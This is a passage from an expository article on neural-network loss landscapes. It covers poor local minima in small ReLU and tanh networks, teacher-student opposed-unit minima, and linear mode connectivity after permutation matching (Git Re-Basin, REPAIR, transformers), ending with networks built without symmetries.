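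Suppose there are two examples, two hidden units and two outputs, and the two target vectors are linearly independent. The hidden outputs then form a 2 × 2 matrix, and the network can fit both examples only if the matrix's determinant is not zero. Swapping the two units swaps the columns and reverses the sign of the determinant. Any path from a global minimum to its swapped copy therefore passes through a determinant of zero, where the loss is positive. A third unit removes this obstacle, because we can reorder the units at constant loss by leaving one idle.

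## Which poor local minima remain when copies are counted as one?

Poor local minima exist even in networks with no parameter symmetry at all. Take a single unit that computes tanh(wx), with no bias and no outgoing weight. Different values of w give different functions, so no setting is a copy of another. Suppose we train this unit to output −0.9 at x = 10 and 0.9 at x = 1, with the loss

(tanh(10w) + 0.9)² + (tanh(w) − 0.9)².

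The global minimum is at w = −0.09, where the loss is 1.01. But once w is above about 0.3, tanh(10w) is almost exactly 1, and small changes in w barely affect the first term. Only the second example still influences training, so w settles at 1.47, where the loss is 3.61.

Peter Auer, Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth proved in 1996 that the number of such minima can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. If the unit has ten inputs and the two examples are repeated for each, with the other nine inputs set to zero, the loss is a sum of ten separate terms, one for each weight. Each weight can settle at either of its two values, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minima. Only one is global, with a loss of 10.1. A typical minimum has five weights at the worse value and a loss of 23.1.

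These traps depend on examples that the unit cannot fit. If some weights w* fit every example and the activation function is strictly increasing, there are no poor minima, because moving from any other weights straight towards w* brings every wrong output closer to its target. This argument fails when there is more than one unit.

### Units that are all off or all on

Adding hidden units to the four-weight network of Świrszcz and colleagues doesn't remove its poor minimum with loss 18. The network is stuck there because its ReLU unit is off at two of the five inputs, and a wider network gets stuck the same way if all its units are off at those inputs. A network with five hidden units could fit all five examples exactly, but it still has a local minimum with loss 18.

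Chulhee Yun, Suvrit Sra and Ali Jadbabaie showed in 2019 that ReLU networks also get stuck in the opposite case, when every unit is on for every training example. The network is then linear on the data and stays linear after any small change to its weights, so if the weights already give the best linear fit, no small change can lower the loss. On the same five examples, the best line has a squared error of 21.17. The four-weight network computes this line at w = 1, b = 2, v = 0.034 and c = 0.448, so that point is another poor local minimum.

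This construction works on ordinary data. Yun and colleagues proved that it gives a poor minimum in networks with one output and at least two ReLU units whenever the inputs are distinct and no linear function fits the examples. Leaky ReLU, which has a small slope instead of a flat one when a unit is off, has the same problem.

Training from an ordinary initialization is unlikely to end at these minima. Biases often start at zero, so each unit switches on or off at the origin. If the data are centred there, a typical unit is on for about half of the examples. Every unit would have to move its switching point outside the data before the network became linear on all the examples.

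### Poor minima with smooth activation functions

In *Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Neural Networks with Almost All Non-Linear Activations*, Tian Ding, Dawei Li and Ruoyu Sun proved that extra width doesn't rule out poor minima for smooth activation functions either. For typical inputs, they found targets for which a network of any width has a poor local minimum.

This can happen with just three training examples. Suppose the inputs are −1, 0 and 1, and the targets are −1, 2 and −1. The network can have any number of tanh units, each with an incoming weight of 0, a bias of −1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and an output bias that makes its output 0 everywhere. The errors (output minus target) are then 1, −2 and 1, and half the sum of their squares is 3.

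These errors sum to zero, and so do their products with the inputs. Adding a constant or a small linear function to the output therefore cannot lower the loss. If a unit's incoming weight changes from 0 to a small number w, only the curvature of tanh could lower the loss, but at a bias of −1 the curvature raises it by about 0.64w². The same holds for every unit, so this is a local minimum at any width, although three units could fit the examples exactly.

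A flat path leads out of this minimum. Moving a unit's bias from −1 to 1 while adjusting the output bias keeps the output at 0. At a bias of 1, tanh curves the other way, and a small incoming weight lowers the loss. Networks with at least as many units as examples always have such paths, because they have no poor valleys. However, gradient descent has no slope to follow along the flat part. The starting point is also very special, since each hidden unit's output is the same for every input.

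### Units that point the wrong way

The best-studied poor minima occur in a problem where a student network is trained to match a teacher network and an exact solution exists. The teacher has M ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Neither network has biases, and all outgoing weights are fixed at 1, which leaves permutation symmetry but rules out rescaling. The loss is half the squared difference between the two networks' outputs, averaged over the full normal distribution of inputs.

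Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir proved in 2018 that this problem has poor local minima with as few as six units in each network. Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections*, describe the method. Gradient descent first finds a candidate point. A computer then verifies that the slope there is at most some tiny number g, that every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least λ, and that the curvature changes at a rate of at most B. At a distance r from the candidate, the loss is therefore higher than at the candidate by at least

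½(λ − Br)r² − gr.

If this is positive for some r, the lowest point within distance r cannot lie on the boundary, so it is a local minimum. The calculation is feasible because the average loss has an exact formula in terms of the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them.

Training usually ends at minima where some student units point in the opposite direction from the teacher units they should match. Let z be the input to one teacher unit, scaled to have variance 1. The student unit opposite it computes ReLU(−z), which equals ReLU(z) − z. If the other units match the teacher exactly, the network's error is −z and the loss is 0.5.

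The other units can cancel most of this error. If each network has 17 units, we can add one eighth of the missing teacher vector to each of the 16 other student units. About half of them are active for a given input, so together they add about 8 × z/8 = z. The cancellation is imperfect because the number of active units varies between inputs, but the loss still drops from 0.5 to 0.033. Turning the opposed unit around without removing these additions would raise the loss to 0.53, so all 17 units have to change together to reach the global minimum.

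*Mean-Field Analysis of Loss Landscapes in Overparameterized Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Huang, 2026) gives the loss after all units have fully adjusted as about 0.0125 with one opposed unit and 0.024, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.054 with two, three, four and five. The final losses cluster around a few values because each level corresponds to a whole number of opposed units. These minima are quite good in absolute terms. Even with five opposed units, the loss is only 7% of the best linear function's loss of 0.77.

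### How symmetry classifies these minima

Yossi Arjevani and Michael Field used symmetry to classify the minima. The student's weights can be written as a table with one row per student unit and one column per teacher direction. At a global minimum, the units can be ordered so that the table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Reordering the rows and columns in the same way leaves this table unchanged. At a minimum with opposed units, this still holds for any reordering that swaps opposed units only with each other. Arjevani and Field found that the known poor minima tend to keep much of the original symmetry, a pattern they called the principle of least symmetry breaking.

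A 17-by-17 table has 289 entries, but with this much symmetry it contains at most six different numbers. Huang and colleagues used this to reduce the conditions for a critical point to 11 equations with 11 unknowns. The losses at the solutions match the final losses of their training runs.

Reordering rows and columns together changes which teacher units are opposed, and therefore the function the student computes, so it is a symmetry of the training problem and not a parameter symmetry. With 17 units, each minimum has 17! (about 3.6 × 10¹⁴) copies that differ only in the order of the student's units. If we count these as one, a single global minimum remains, along with 17 different minima with one opposed unit, 136 with two and 680 with three. Minima with the same number of opposed units have exactly the same loss only because the teacher is perfectly symmetric. In simulations with random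 teachers, whose weight vectors were only nearly perpendicular, Huang and colleagues found that these losses spread out, more so with fewer inputs.

The rough calculation with tilted units also suggests that the leftover error shrinks as M grows. This error comes from random variation in the number of active units and adds about 1/(2(M − 1)) to the loss. But not every family of poor minima improves with network size. *Hidden Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Arjevani, 2023) distinguishes families whose loss approaches zero as the number of inputs grows from families whose loss stays above a fixed level. The second kind are called "hidden" because standard training methods do not find them in practice.

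### How often training reaches them

Huang and colleagues counted where training ended for a teacher with 17 units, using 10,000 random starts for each student width:

| Opposed units | 17 student units | 18 student units | 19 student units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (global minimum) | 13.09% | 59.29% | 99.63% |
| 1 | 27.52% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 | 29.05% | 2.10% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 18.94% | 10.83% | 0.31% |
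| 4 | 7.55% | 8.99% | 0.00% |

Most of the remaining runs ended with more opposed units or had not settled.

The 99.63% figure is uncertain because another table in the same paper gives only 77.50% for plain gradient descent with 19 student units. The two tables also differ at 18 units, with 59.29% and 64.18%, a gap too large to be chance in samples of 10,000 runs. The paper doesn't explain the differences, but some setting, such as the length of training or the cutoff for counting a loss as zero, probably differed. Huang's thesis repeats the 99.63% and omits the other table. When the outgoing weights were trained too, 99.48% of runs succeeded. Two extra units clearly help, but the success rate of plain gradient descent with them could be anywhere between 77.50% and 99.63%.

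The first column is close to the 13%, 28%, 29%, 18% and 8% expected if each unit independently had an 11% chance of ending up opposed. If so, larger networks fail more often partly because they have more units that can end up opposed. The chance for each unit also seems to rise with network size. With equal numbers of student and teacher units, 66% of runs succeeded at 10 units and 5% at 20, which corresponds to a chance of about 4% and 14% per unit, respectively.

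A fixed number of extra student units therefore helps less as the teacher grows. With one extra unit, 99.7% of runs succeeded when the teacher had 8 units, but 44% did when it had 19.

### What one extra unit changes

With 18 student units, no run ended with exactly one opposed unit, and Huang and colleagues found no stable solution of that kind. If we add an idle unit to a minimum of the 17-unit student, training can escape after a small random disturbance. In the remaining minima with two or more opposed units, the extra unit has nonzero weights and takes part in the compensation, so these are not 17-unit minima with an idle unit attached. Its contribution lowers the loss with two opposed units from about 0.024 to 0.012.

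It is less clear how easily the weights can escape these minima. To find out, Huang and colleagues placed a chain of points between two reordered copies of the same minimum and repeatedly moved the points downhill while keeping them evenly spaced. With 17 student units, the chain crossed barriers. With 18, most of the reported paths had constant loss, although some paths between minima with two opposed units fell to zero loss and one still had a barrier. In a thesis, Huang reports that the chains tend to slide into the global minimum, which suggests that the poor minima have very narrow basins. Huang treats these results as exploratory because they depend on numerical details such as the number of points in the chain.

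Huang and colleagues show that with many inputs and a very small learning rate, SGD using fresh examples follows the same path as gradient flow. It therefore stops at the same minima, although noise in SGD might otherwise help the weights escape narrow basins. Training the outgoing weights doesn't help equal-sized networks either, since the success rate stays at 13%.

The activation function matters. Opposed units also appeared with leaky ReLU, but not in a few runs with an S-shaped function similar to tanh. This fits the explanation above, because reversing a ReLU unit leaves a linear error that other units can reproduce, whereas reversing an S-shaped unit with a fixed outgoing weight flips the sign of its whole output.

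Huang and colleagues prevented compensation by forcing the student's weight vectors to stay perpendicular and equally long. The discrete loss levels disappeared, but no run with 17 units reached the global minimum. Most final losses were between 0.18 and 0.30, far above the discrete levels seen without the constraint.

### A minimum that survives at every width

Zimmermann and colleagues prove that adding units cannot always remove a poor local minimum. Their teacher network has two inputs and three ReLU units, with weight vectors of length 1 at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. The student's outgoing weights are also trained. The student has a poor local minimum with all outgoing weights positive, no matter how many units it has beyond the first three.

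With three student units, the minimum is strict once we count rescaled copies as one. Zimmermann and colleagues count them as one by describing each unit only by its direction and overall strength. For wider students, they split one of the three units into several with the same direction, which turns the minimum into a flat region. They checked the proofs with Lean, a proof-checking program.

They also show that, in a network with two inputs, a critical point with positive outgoing weights has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units. This teacher has three units, so even a student with a thousand units has at most six directions at such a point. The poor minimum still exists, with its units gathered in a few directions. This is consistent with the theorems on infinitely wide networks, which concern what training reaches when it starts with units spread over all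 directions.

A skip connection can remove such minima. It adds a linear function of the input, b·x, to the output, and b is trained along with the other weights. Since ReLU(−z) + z = ReLU(z), the skip connection can supply exactly the missing linear term when a unit's weights have the wrong sign. Without the skip connection, the other units can only approximate this term.

The skip connection also creates a new parameter symmetry. Reversing any hidden unit and changing b to compensate leaves the network's function unchanged. An exact solution with some units reversed is therefore a copy of the global minimum, so the additional symmetry makes the problem easier here.

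Reversed units are not the only possible source of poor minima, so the theorem needs a longer proof and several conditions:

- The inputs are normally distributed, and the loss is an average over all possible inputs.
- The networks have one hidden layer of ReLU units, one output and no biases.
- The teacher's outgoing weights are positive, and its incoming weight vectors all lie in one plane.
- The student has a skip connection and at least as many hidden units as the teacher.

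Under these conditions, every local minimum with no negative outgoing weights has zero loss. The theorem doesn't rule out poor minima with some negative outgoing weights. It also doesn't cover the 17-unit teacher, because 17 perpendicular vectors cannot lie in a plane. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the vectors don't need to be perpendicular.

The result for finite data is weaker. Given enough suitable examples, it rules out poor minima that are the lowest points within a fixed distance, but those that are lowest only within a smaller distance may remain. The theorem doesn't show that gradient descent converges, and it doesn't cover deep networks, where skip connections usually bypass hidden layers rather than link the input directly to the output.

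### Larger networks

There are no comparable figures for how often large networks trained on ordinary data end at a poor minimum, because the lowest possible loss is usually unknown. The results for small networks cannot be extrapolated to large ones, because success became rarer when teacher and student grew together but more common when only the student grew, and it is rarely clear which case a large model resembles.

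Results for two-layer ReLU networks suggest that the outcome of training also depends on the starting weights and the amount of data. In *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay requires both large overparametrization and initialization*, Boursier, Bowditch and colleagues (2025) show that a sufficiently wide network trained with weight decay has a landscape free of poor local minima. Width alone is not enough, however, because training from small starting weights can still end at a poor minimum.

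In *Simplicity Bias and Optimization Threshold in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion describe how trained models reach a global minimum of the training loss up to some number of training examples, but end at spurious local minima beyond it. They cite observations of this in image-generating diffusion models and in models that learn a task from examples in their input. They attribute it to the units aligning with a few directions early in training, which leads the network to a simple function close to the true one. Such a network fits the noise in its training examples less closely than a network at the global minimum, so its training loss is higher, but it can do better on new inputs.

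## Do separately trained networks share one basin once their hidden units are matched?

Two networks trained from different random starts usually have a high loss barrier between them, even if both perform well. In very wide image classifiers, reordering the hidden units of one network to match the other can remove almost all of this barrier, but at ordinary widths a large barrier often remains. Recent experiments also show that two networks can have no barrier between them without being similar.

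### Curved paths between minima

Two 2018 papers, Garipov and colleagues' *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* and Draxler and colleagues' *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, reported that curved paths of low loss connect separately trained networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, training and test loss are almost constant along these curves. The straight line between two such networks usually crosses much higher loss.

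The toy loss (vw − 1)² shows how both can be true. It is zero at (v, w) = (2, ½), at (½, 2), and all along the curve vw = 1 that connects them. Halfway along the straight line between these minima, v and w are both 1.25 and the loss is 0.32. For the minima at (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the loss at the midpoint is 600, although the same zero-loss curve connects them. Zhao and colleagues also derive examples in which the barrier on the straight line has no upper limit. A high barrier on the straight line therefore doesn't prove that two minima lie in separate valleys.

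In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) found that low-loss regions of several dimensions, not just curves, join many separately trained networks.

These results show that good solutions are not isolated from one another. They provide little evidence about poor minima, because training had already found a good solution at both ends of each path. The researchers also had to fix both ends and search for a path between them, so training would not necessarily follow these paths.

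### The one-basin conjecture

A straight line is a stricter test, because there is nothing to adjust between the two ends. The loss barrier between weight settings θ₁ and θ₂ is

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂)],

where α runs from 0 to 1. The formula compares the loss on the line with a loss that changes at a constant rate from one end to the other. Some papers subtract the plain average of the two losses instead, which gives the same result when the losses are equal. If no two points in a region have a barrier between them, the loss is convex there. Experiments can only check some of these pairs, usually the trained networks themselves.

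In 2021, Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* that permutation symmetry is the only reason for these barriers. They proposed that if a network is wide enough, we can reorder the hidden units of most solutions that SGD finds so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. The many basins would then be copies of a single one. The conjecture leaves out rescaling because SGD tends to settle on weights of balanced size, whereas it is equally likely to reach any ordering of the units.

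They trained more than 3,000 networks to test it. Without reordering, the barrier first rose and then fell as networks got wider, and it rose steeply as they got deeper. On MNIST it was 0.017 for a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, but 0.885 for ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers and connections that skip some of them.

For the main test, Entezari and colleagues made copies of one trained network by shuffling its hidden units at random. These copies certainly share one basin after reordering, since undoing the shuffle makes them identical. Before reordering, the barriers between the copies closely resembled those between separately trained networks, across different widths, depths and data sets. This is weaker evidence that separately trained networks share a basin than it looks. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) points out that the same result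 would appear if solutions fell into several distinct families, as long as the barriers within a family were as high as those between families.

A direct search for good reorderings by simulated annealing removed the barrier between some shallow networks on MNIST but did not lower it between deep ones. The search also failed on shuffled copies of deep networks, for which a perfect reordering exists, so its failure on separately trained ones is not evidence against the conjecture.

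Entezari and colleagues proved one theorem, for networks with a single hidden layer of ReLU units and random, untrained weights. With h hidden units and d inputs, some reordering of one network's hidden units brings the output of the interpolated network within about h^(−1/(2d+4)) of the interpolation between the two networks' outputs. For MNIST images, which have 784 pixels, halving this bound takes roughly 2¹⁵⁷² times as many units. The theorem therefore shows that a barrier can vanish as width goes to infinity, but not that it vanishes at any practical width.

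### Matching units by their weights

Ainsworth and colleagues replaced the random search with a much faster method called weight matching. It looks for the order of network B's units that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's. Reordering doesn't change the sum of B's squared weights, so the closest order is also the one that maximises the sum of the products of corresponding weights.

With one hidden layer, this is an assignment problem. Make a table with a row for each unit of A and a column for each unit of B, and enter how well their weights match. Then choose one entry from every row and column so that the total is as large as possible. Fast algorithms solve such problems exactly. With two or more hidden layers the choices interact, since reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the joint problem is NP-hard, which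 means that no fast exact method is known. They therefore solve it one layer at a time:

1. Start with B's units in their original order.
2. Pick a hidden layer and keep the order of all the others fixed. For each pair of units, one from A and one from B, add up the products of their incoming weights and the products of their outgoing weights.
3. Solve the resulting assignment problem and reorder the layer.
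4. Go on to the other layers, and repeat until no layer changes.

The procedure must end, because each change raises the total and the number of possible orders is finite. But it can end at a poor result that no change to a single layer improves.

Their smallest example uses two networks, each with two hidden layers of two units and no activation function. With the example's small constant set to 0.1, both networks have weights of 1 and 1.1 from the input to the first and second units of the first layer. In network A, a weight of 1 connects the first units of the two layers, and the output is the value of the first unit in the second layer. A weight of 0.1 connects the second units, but it doesn't affect the output. In network B, a weight of 1 connects the second units, and the output is the value of the second unit in the second layer. All other weights are zero, so A computes x and B computes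 1.1x.

| Step | Input weights | Middle weights | Output weights | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 2.21 | 0.10 | 0 | 2.31 |
| Swap B's second layer | 2.21 | 0 | 1 | 3.21 |
| Swap B's first layer | 2.20 | 1 | 1 | 4.20 |

If the method starts with the first layer, it leaves that layer unchanged, because a swap would lower the total to 2.20. Swapping the second layer then raises the total to 3.21, after which a swap in the first layer raises it further. The average of the two matched networks computes 1.05x, halfway between the originals. A method that goes through the layers only once and compares only incoming weights would leave B unchanged, and the average would compute about 0.55x.

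*Git Re-Basin* also describes two alternatives to weight matching. Activation matching pairs units whose outputs on the training examples are similar. The other method reorders the units to directly lower the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. It gave the lowest barriers but took far more computation. Weight matching took three seconds for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units.

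### How much width does matching need?

On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier between networks with three hidden layers of 512 units. On CIFAR-10, Ainsworth and colleagues found the first pair of separately trained ResNets with no barrier after matching, but only by making them much wider than usual. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (Ito, Yamada and colleagues, 2025) gives the necessary widths as 32 times the standard for ResNet-20 and 4 times for VGG-16, a convolutional network without skip connections.

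On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, weight matching cut the barrier between two ResNet-50 networks by 67%. Averaging the matched networks' weights gave a network that classified 51% of the test images correctly. Accuracy fell to about 7% when the method made only one pass through the layers, so repeating the passes matters as much in a deep network as it does in the two-unit example.

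Ainsworth and colleagues list the cases where they knew matching failed, including narrow networks, networks early in training, VGG networks on MNIST, and MNIST networks trained with an unsuitable learning rate. They conclude that permutation symmetry is a necessary part of the explanation but not all of it.

More recently, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) also report in *BUMP* that ResNet-20 networks of standard and double width still have large barriers between them on CIFAR-10 after weight matching. In a few trials by Ainsworth and colleagues, weight matching perfectly recovered a random shuffle of an exact copy's hidden units after three or four passes through the layers. Ordinary networks from separate runs are evidently not just shuffled copies of each other, although a better reordering than the one found may exist.

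However, matched networks have something in common. At 16 times the standard width, Kiss and colleagues moved a network a tenth of the way towards its matched partner, and its test accuracy rose by 0.18 percentage points on average. Moving towards an unmatched partner lowered accuracy by 0.07 points, and moving the same distance in a random direction barely changed accuracy. The gain was small but consistent across 50 pairs.

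### Why averaging weakens the signal

Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that part of the barrier in deep networks comes from the averaging itself. In the first layer, the input to a unit of the midpoint network is the average of the inputs to the two matched units. If both inputs have variance V and their correlation is ρ, the variance of their average is

V(1 + ρ)/2.

Perfectly matched units would have ρ = 1 and lose no variance. Jordan and colleagues typically measured a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves only 70% of the variance. If every layer lost the same share, less than 3% would remain after ten layers. The calculation is exact only for the first layer, but measurements show the same trend in later layers. In a network with 35 layers, the last units gave almost the same output for every image, so the network could no longer distinguish the images.

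One way to lower the accuracy barrier between matched networks is to rescale and shift each unit of the midpoint network until the mean and spread of its activity match the average of the two originals. This cut the barrier for ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76 to 20 percentage points. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it removed 90% of the barrier, leaving 1.5 points.

These corrections change the weights, so the repaired network no longer lies on the straight line between the two networks, and the loss barrier along that line remains. The repair shows that the midpoint network keeps much of the information needed for the task, even when it performs poorly beforehand. The correlation of 0.4 means that many matched units compute quite different things.

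### Transformers and mixtures of experts

Reordering hidden units often leaves a loss barrier between separately trained transformers, which also have other symmetries. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) matches each part of the network according to that part's symmetries.

The method reorders the ordinary hidden units in the layers between attention layers as before, and also reorders the attention heads. It compares heads using the products of each head's weight matrices, which the head's continuous symmetry leaves unchanged.

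The remaining symmetry is in the residual stream, the list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. If the network normalises this list only by its overall size, we can rotate the list and adjust all the weights that read from it or write to it without changing the network's function. A more common normalisation also subtracts the mean, but we can move this step into the neighbouring weights. The same rotation must apply throughout the network, and a standard formula gives the rotation that brings two sets of weights closest together.

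With these methods, Theus and colleagues found the first straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained transformers, both image classifiers and GPT-2 language models. In one version, they start from weight matching and then train the transformations to lower the loss along the path. They also try "soft" reorderings that mix several units. These preserve the network's function only approximately, so a low barrier after a soft reordering is weaker evidence about the original networks.

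Many large language models are mixtures of experts, in which a gate decides how much each of several smaller networks, the experts, contributes for a given input. In *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures*, Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove that, apart from special cases, such a gate has only two kinds of symmetry. We can reorder the experts together with their gate weights, and we can add the same amount to every expert's score. They report linear mode connectivity after matching the experts, both in networks that use all experts for each input and in those that use only a few.

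According to the summary of the field in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), linear connectivity typically fails for the raw weights but often appears once symmetries are taken into account. The exceptions include language models as well as narrow image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues cite work in which language models without a barrier-free line between them generalise in different ways.

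### Very wide networks need no matching

Ito and colleagues then found that sufficiently wide networks can be averaged without matching. As separately trained networks got wider, averaging their weights in the original order gave accuracy closer to that of the originals. At 32 times the standard width, averaging pairs of ResNet-20 networks lowered accuracy by 2.7 percentage points without matching and 5.1 points with it. For VGG-11 at 16 times the standard width, the drops were 1.3 and 7.0 points. Each figure is a mean over only three pairs, and the results vary by several points, so they don't prove that matching does harm. Accuracy also stayed high when the units were shuffled at random before averaging.

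The losses after matching are larger than you would expect from the zero barrier in *Git Re-Basin*. This is probably because the networks were trained differently. If so, the result of matching depends on more than width.

Idle units make it easier to see how an average can work without matching. Suppose A computes ReLU(x) with its first hidden unit and B computes ReLU(−x) with its second. All other weights are zero. Averaging halves both the incoming and the outgoing weight of each working unit, so the average network computes

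¼ReLU(x) + ¼ReLU(−x).

This is half the average of the two outputs. Doubling it gives exactly the prediction of an ensemble, which runs both networks and averages their outputs. The two networks share no working units and compute different functions, yet neither interferes with the other.

Wide networks come close to this situation without leaving half their units idle. Each trained network uses only a small share of the directions in weight space, so the weights of one network respond very little to the hidden activity of the other, and the average network carries out both computations side by side. When Ito and colleagues reduced weight decay, the networks used more directions and the effect disappeared.

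Halving the weights in every layer makes the final outputs much smaller. This doesn't affect which class has the largest output, but it brings the predicted probabilities closer together and raises the cross-entropy. Ito and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the outputs by a constant. They choose the constant on 20% of the test images and measure the loss on the rest. With this correction, the barrier is close to zero in the widest networks.

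If a random order of hidden units removes the barrier between two very wide networks as well as matching does, then matching isn't what removes it, and a low barrier is poor evidence that the networks are copies of each other. A low barrier in the rescaled loss is also weak evidence that they share a basin, because gradient descent follows the original cross-entropy, which still rises along the straight line between them.

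Avoiding interference works at ordinary widths too, if the units are in a suitable order. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, searched for reorderings that make each network's weights respond as little as possible to the other's activity. Weight matching pairs similar units, whereas this method keeps the two computations apart. The table gives the test accuracy in percent for the original networks and for their averages:

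| Networks and data | Original | Not reordered | Weight matching | Least interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard width, CIFAR-10 | 86.7 | 60.9 | 80.4 | 87.0 |
| ResNet-20, 16× width, CIFAR-10 | 91.9 | 82.8 | 85.3 | 92.0 |
| VGG-11, 2× width, CIFAR-100 | 65.6 | 37.9 | 54.2 | 64.6 |
| ResNet-20, 32× width, CIFAR-100 | 74.5 | 61.4 | 61.4 | 73.2 |

(CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, with 100 classes.) The barriers that remain at ordinary widths therefore depend partly on which reordering of the hidden units one looks for. But the reorderings that come closest to removing the barriers do not make the networks similar.

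Ito and colleagues trained one ResNet-20 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and another on the other five, reordered the hidden units of one, and added the two networks' weights. The combined network classified 83.3% of test images from all ten classes correctly, compared with 79.5% for an ensemble of the two. Reordering by weight matching did worse than not reordering at all. There is no reason to expect networks trained on different classes to be copies of each other, so we can't conclude that they began in the same basin because they combine well.

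### Pairs, groups and poor minima

Most of these experiments match two networks at a time. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, call this weak connectivity, because each pair may need its own reordering. Only strong connectivity would put every solution in a single basin. It requires one fixed ordering of each network's hidden units that removes the barriers between all the networks at once.

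To test strong connectivity, Sharma and colleagues trained three networks, A, B and C, and matched A and B to C. The barrier between A and B was much higher than when they matched the two directly. It shrank as the networks got wider, so strong connectivity may hold in very wide networks, but there is little direct evidence for it. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five MNIST networks into one, which had 43% lower test loss than the originals and still classified 99.5% of the training images correctly. However, *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that their method matches each network to the average of the others, which need not lie in a basin.

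The formal version of the conjecture is stronger still, because it requires a single reordering of a network to remove its barrier to every other typical solution. The set of typical solutions plausibly includes every reordered copy of its members, since SGD reaches each copy equally often. If it does, typical solutions must have no barrier between them in any order, because reordering two networks in the same way doesn't change the barrier between them. Ordinary networks don't behave like this, although the very wide networks of Ito and colleagues come close once their outputs are rescaled.

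The weaker claim about pairs is almost impossible to refute by experiment, because a good match may exist even if the search doesn't find it. In experiments by Sharma and colleagues, for example, weight matching found no good reordering for VGG-16 networks during roughly the first 80 passes through the data. But the reordering it found at the end of training also worked for the earlier networks, lowering the error barrier from about 70% to between 3% and 8% at every stage. Networks built without permutation symmetry avoid this problem because they don't need to be matched.

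The conjecture also covers only solutions that SGD finds. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed two networks that no reordering can connect. Both have two hidden layers of two ReLU units and classify points in a square, where x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1. A point is positive if x₁ is negative and x₂ is positive. Network A checks x₂ in its first layer and x₁ in its second, while B checks them in the opposite order. Within the square, both compute exactly

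−ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₂),

and they classify a point as positive if the result is at least zero.

There are only four ways to reorder B's units. For two of them, the average of A and B outputs −1 everywhere, so it classifies every point as negative. For the other two, it classifies every point with x₁ ≤ x₂ as positive. All four averages misclassify a quarter of the square. The barrier therefore comes from how the two networks divide the computation between their layers, not from a difference in what they compute on the data. SGD seems not to produce such pairs in wide networks, and nobody has fully explained why.

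The barrier formula provides a stricter test for poor local minima than most of these experiments. If two networks have different losses and zero barrier between them, the loss along the line connecting them never rises above the linear interpolation between their losses. Any step along this line from the worse network towards the better one, however small, therefore lowers the loss, so the worse network cannot be at a local minimum. This also holds after matching, because reordering a network's units doesn't change whether it is at a minimum.

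In the teacher-student experiments of Huang and colleagues, runs with 17 student units ended at local minima with several different losses. Reordering the hidden units cannot remove the barriers between those minima and the global one. This doesn't contradict the conjecture, which covers only sufficiently wide networks. In the experiments with image classifiers, both networks usually reached almost the same low loss, so the absence of a barrier between them is not evidence about poor minima that neither run came near.

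## What changes when a network is built without symmetries?

Networks built without permutation symmetry can have much lower loss barriers between separate training runs, and their loss falls more steadily from the initial to the final weights. But they often train more slowly and fit the training data less well. The changes that remove the symmetry also affect training in other ways, so these results are hard to interpret.

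A network can still have poor minima after its symmetries are removed. In the four-weight network, for example, fixing v at 1 rules out rescaling but leaves the poor minimum in place.

### Fixing some of each unit's weights

Lim and colleagues designed two kinds of asymmetric network. The more successful one holds a different random subset of each unit's incoming weights constant during training. A layer's weight matrix becomes

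W′ = M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries. W holds the trainable weights and F the fixed ones. The mask M has a 1 for each trainable weight and a 0 for each fixed one, and no two of its rows are the same.

For example, take two tanh units with inputs x₁ and x₂, and fix one incoming weight of each at 1:

f(x) = v₁tanh(x₁ + ax₂) + v₂tanh(bx₁ + x₂).

If a = 2, b = 3 and the outgoing weights are not zero, an ordinary network has eight weight settings that compute this function. Only one of them has the required values for both fixed weights. Fixing the two weights at 0 instead gives v₁tanh(ax₂) + v₂tanh(bx₁). The units can no longer be swapped, because each responds to a different input. But flipping the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights still leaves the function unchanged, so four weight settings compute the same function.

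Lim and colleagues prove that this design has no permutation symmetry if all fixed weights are 0 and every unit has at least one trainable incoming weight. Their experiments used large fixed weights, which the proof doesn't cover. These typically had a standard deviation of around 1, compared with about 0.03 for the trained weights, and they found that this difference in size was important. They also expect the fixed weights to rule out rescaling, but have not proved it.

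Another theorem in the paper shows that wide enough networks of this kind can still approximate any continuous function, provided the number of fixed weights per unit grows slowly enough with width. The proof uses four layers of weights to reproduce an ordinary network with two. Reordering the ordinary network's hidden units gives other weight settings for the larger network that compute the same function, so some functions still have many such settings, as the paper acknowledges.

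### An activation function that mixes units

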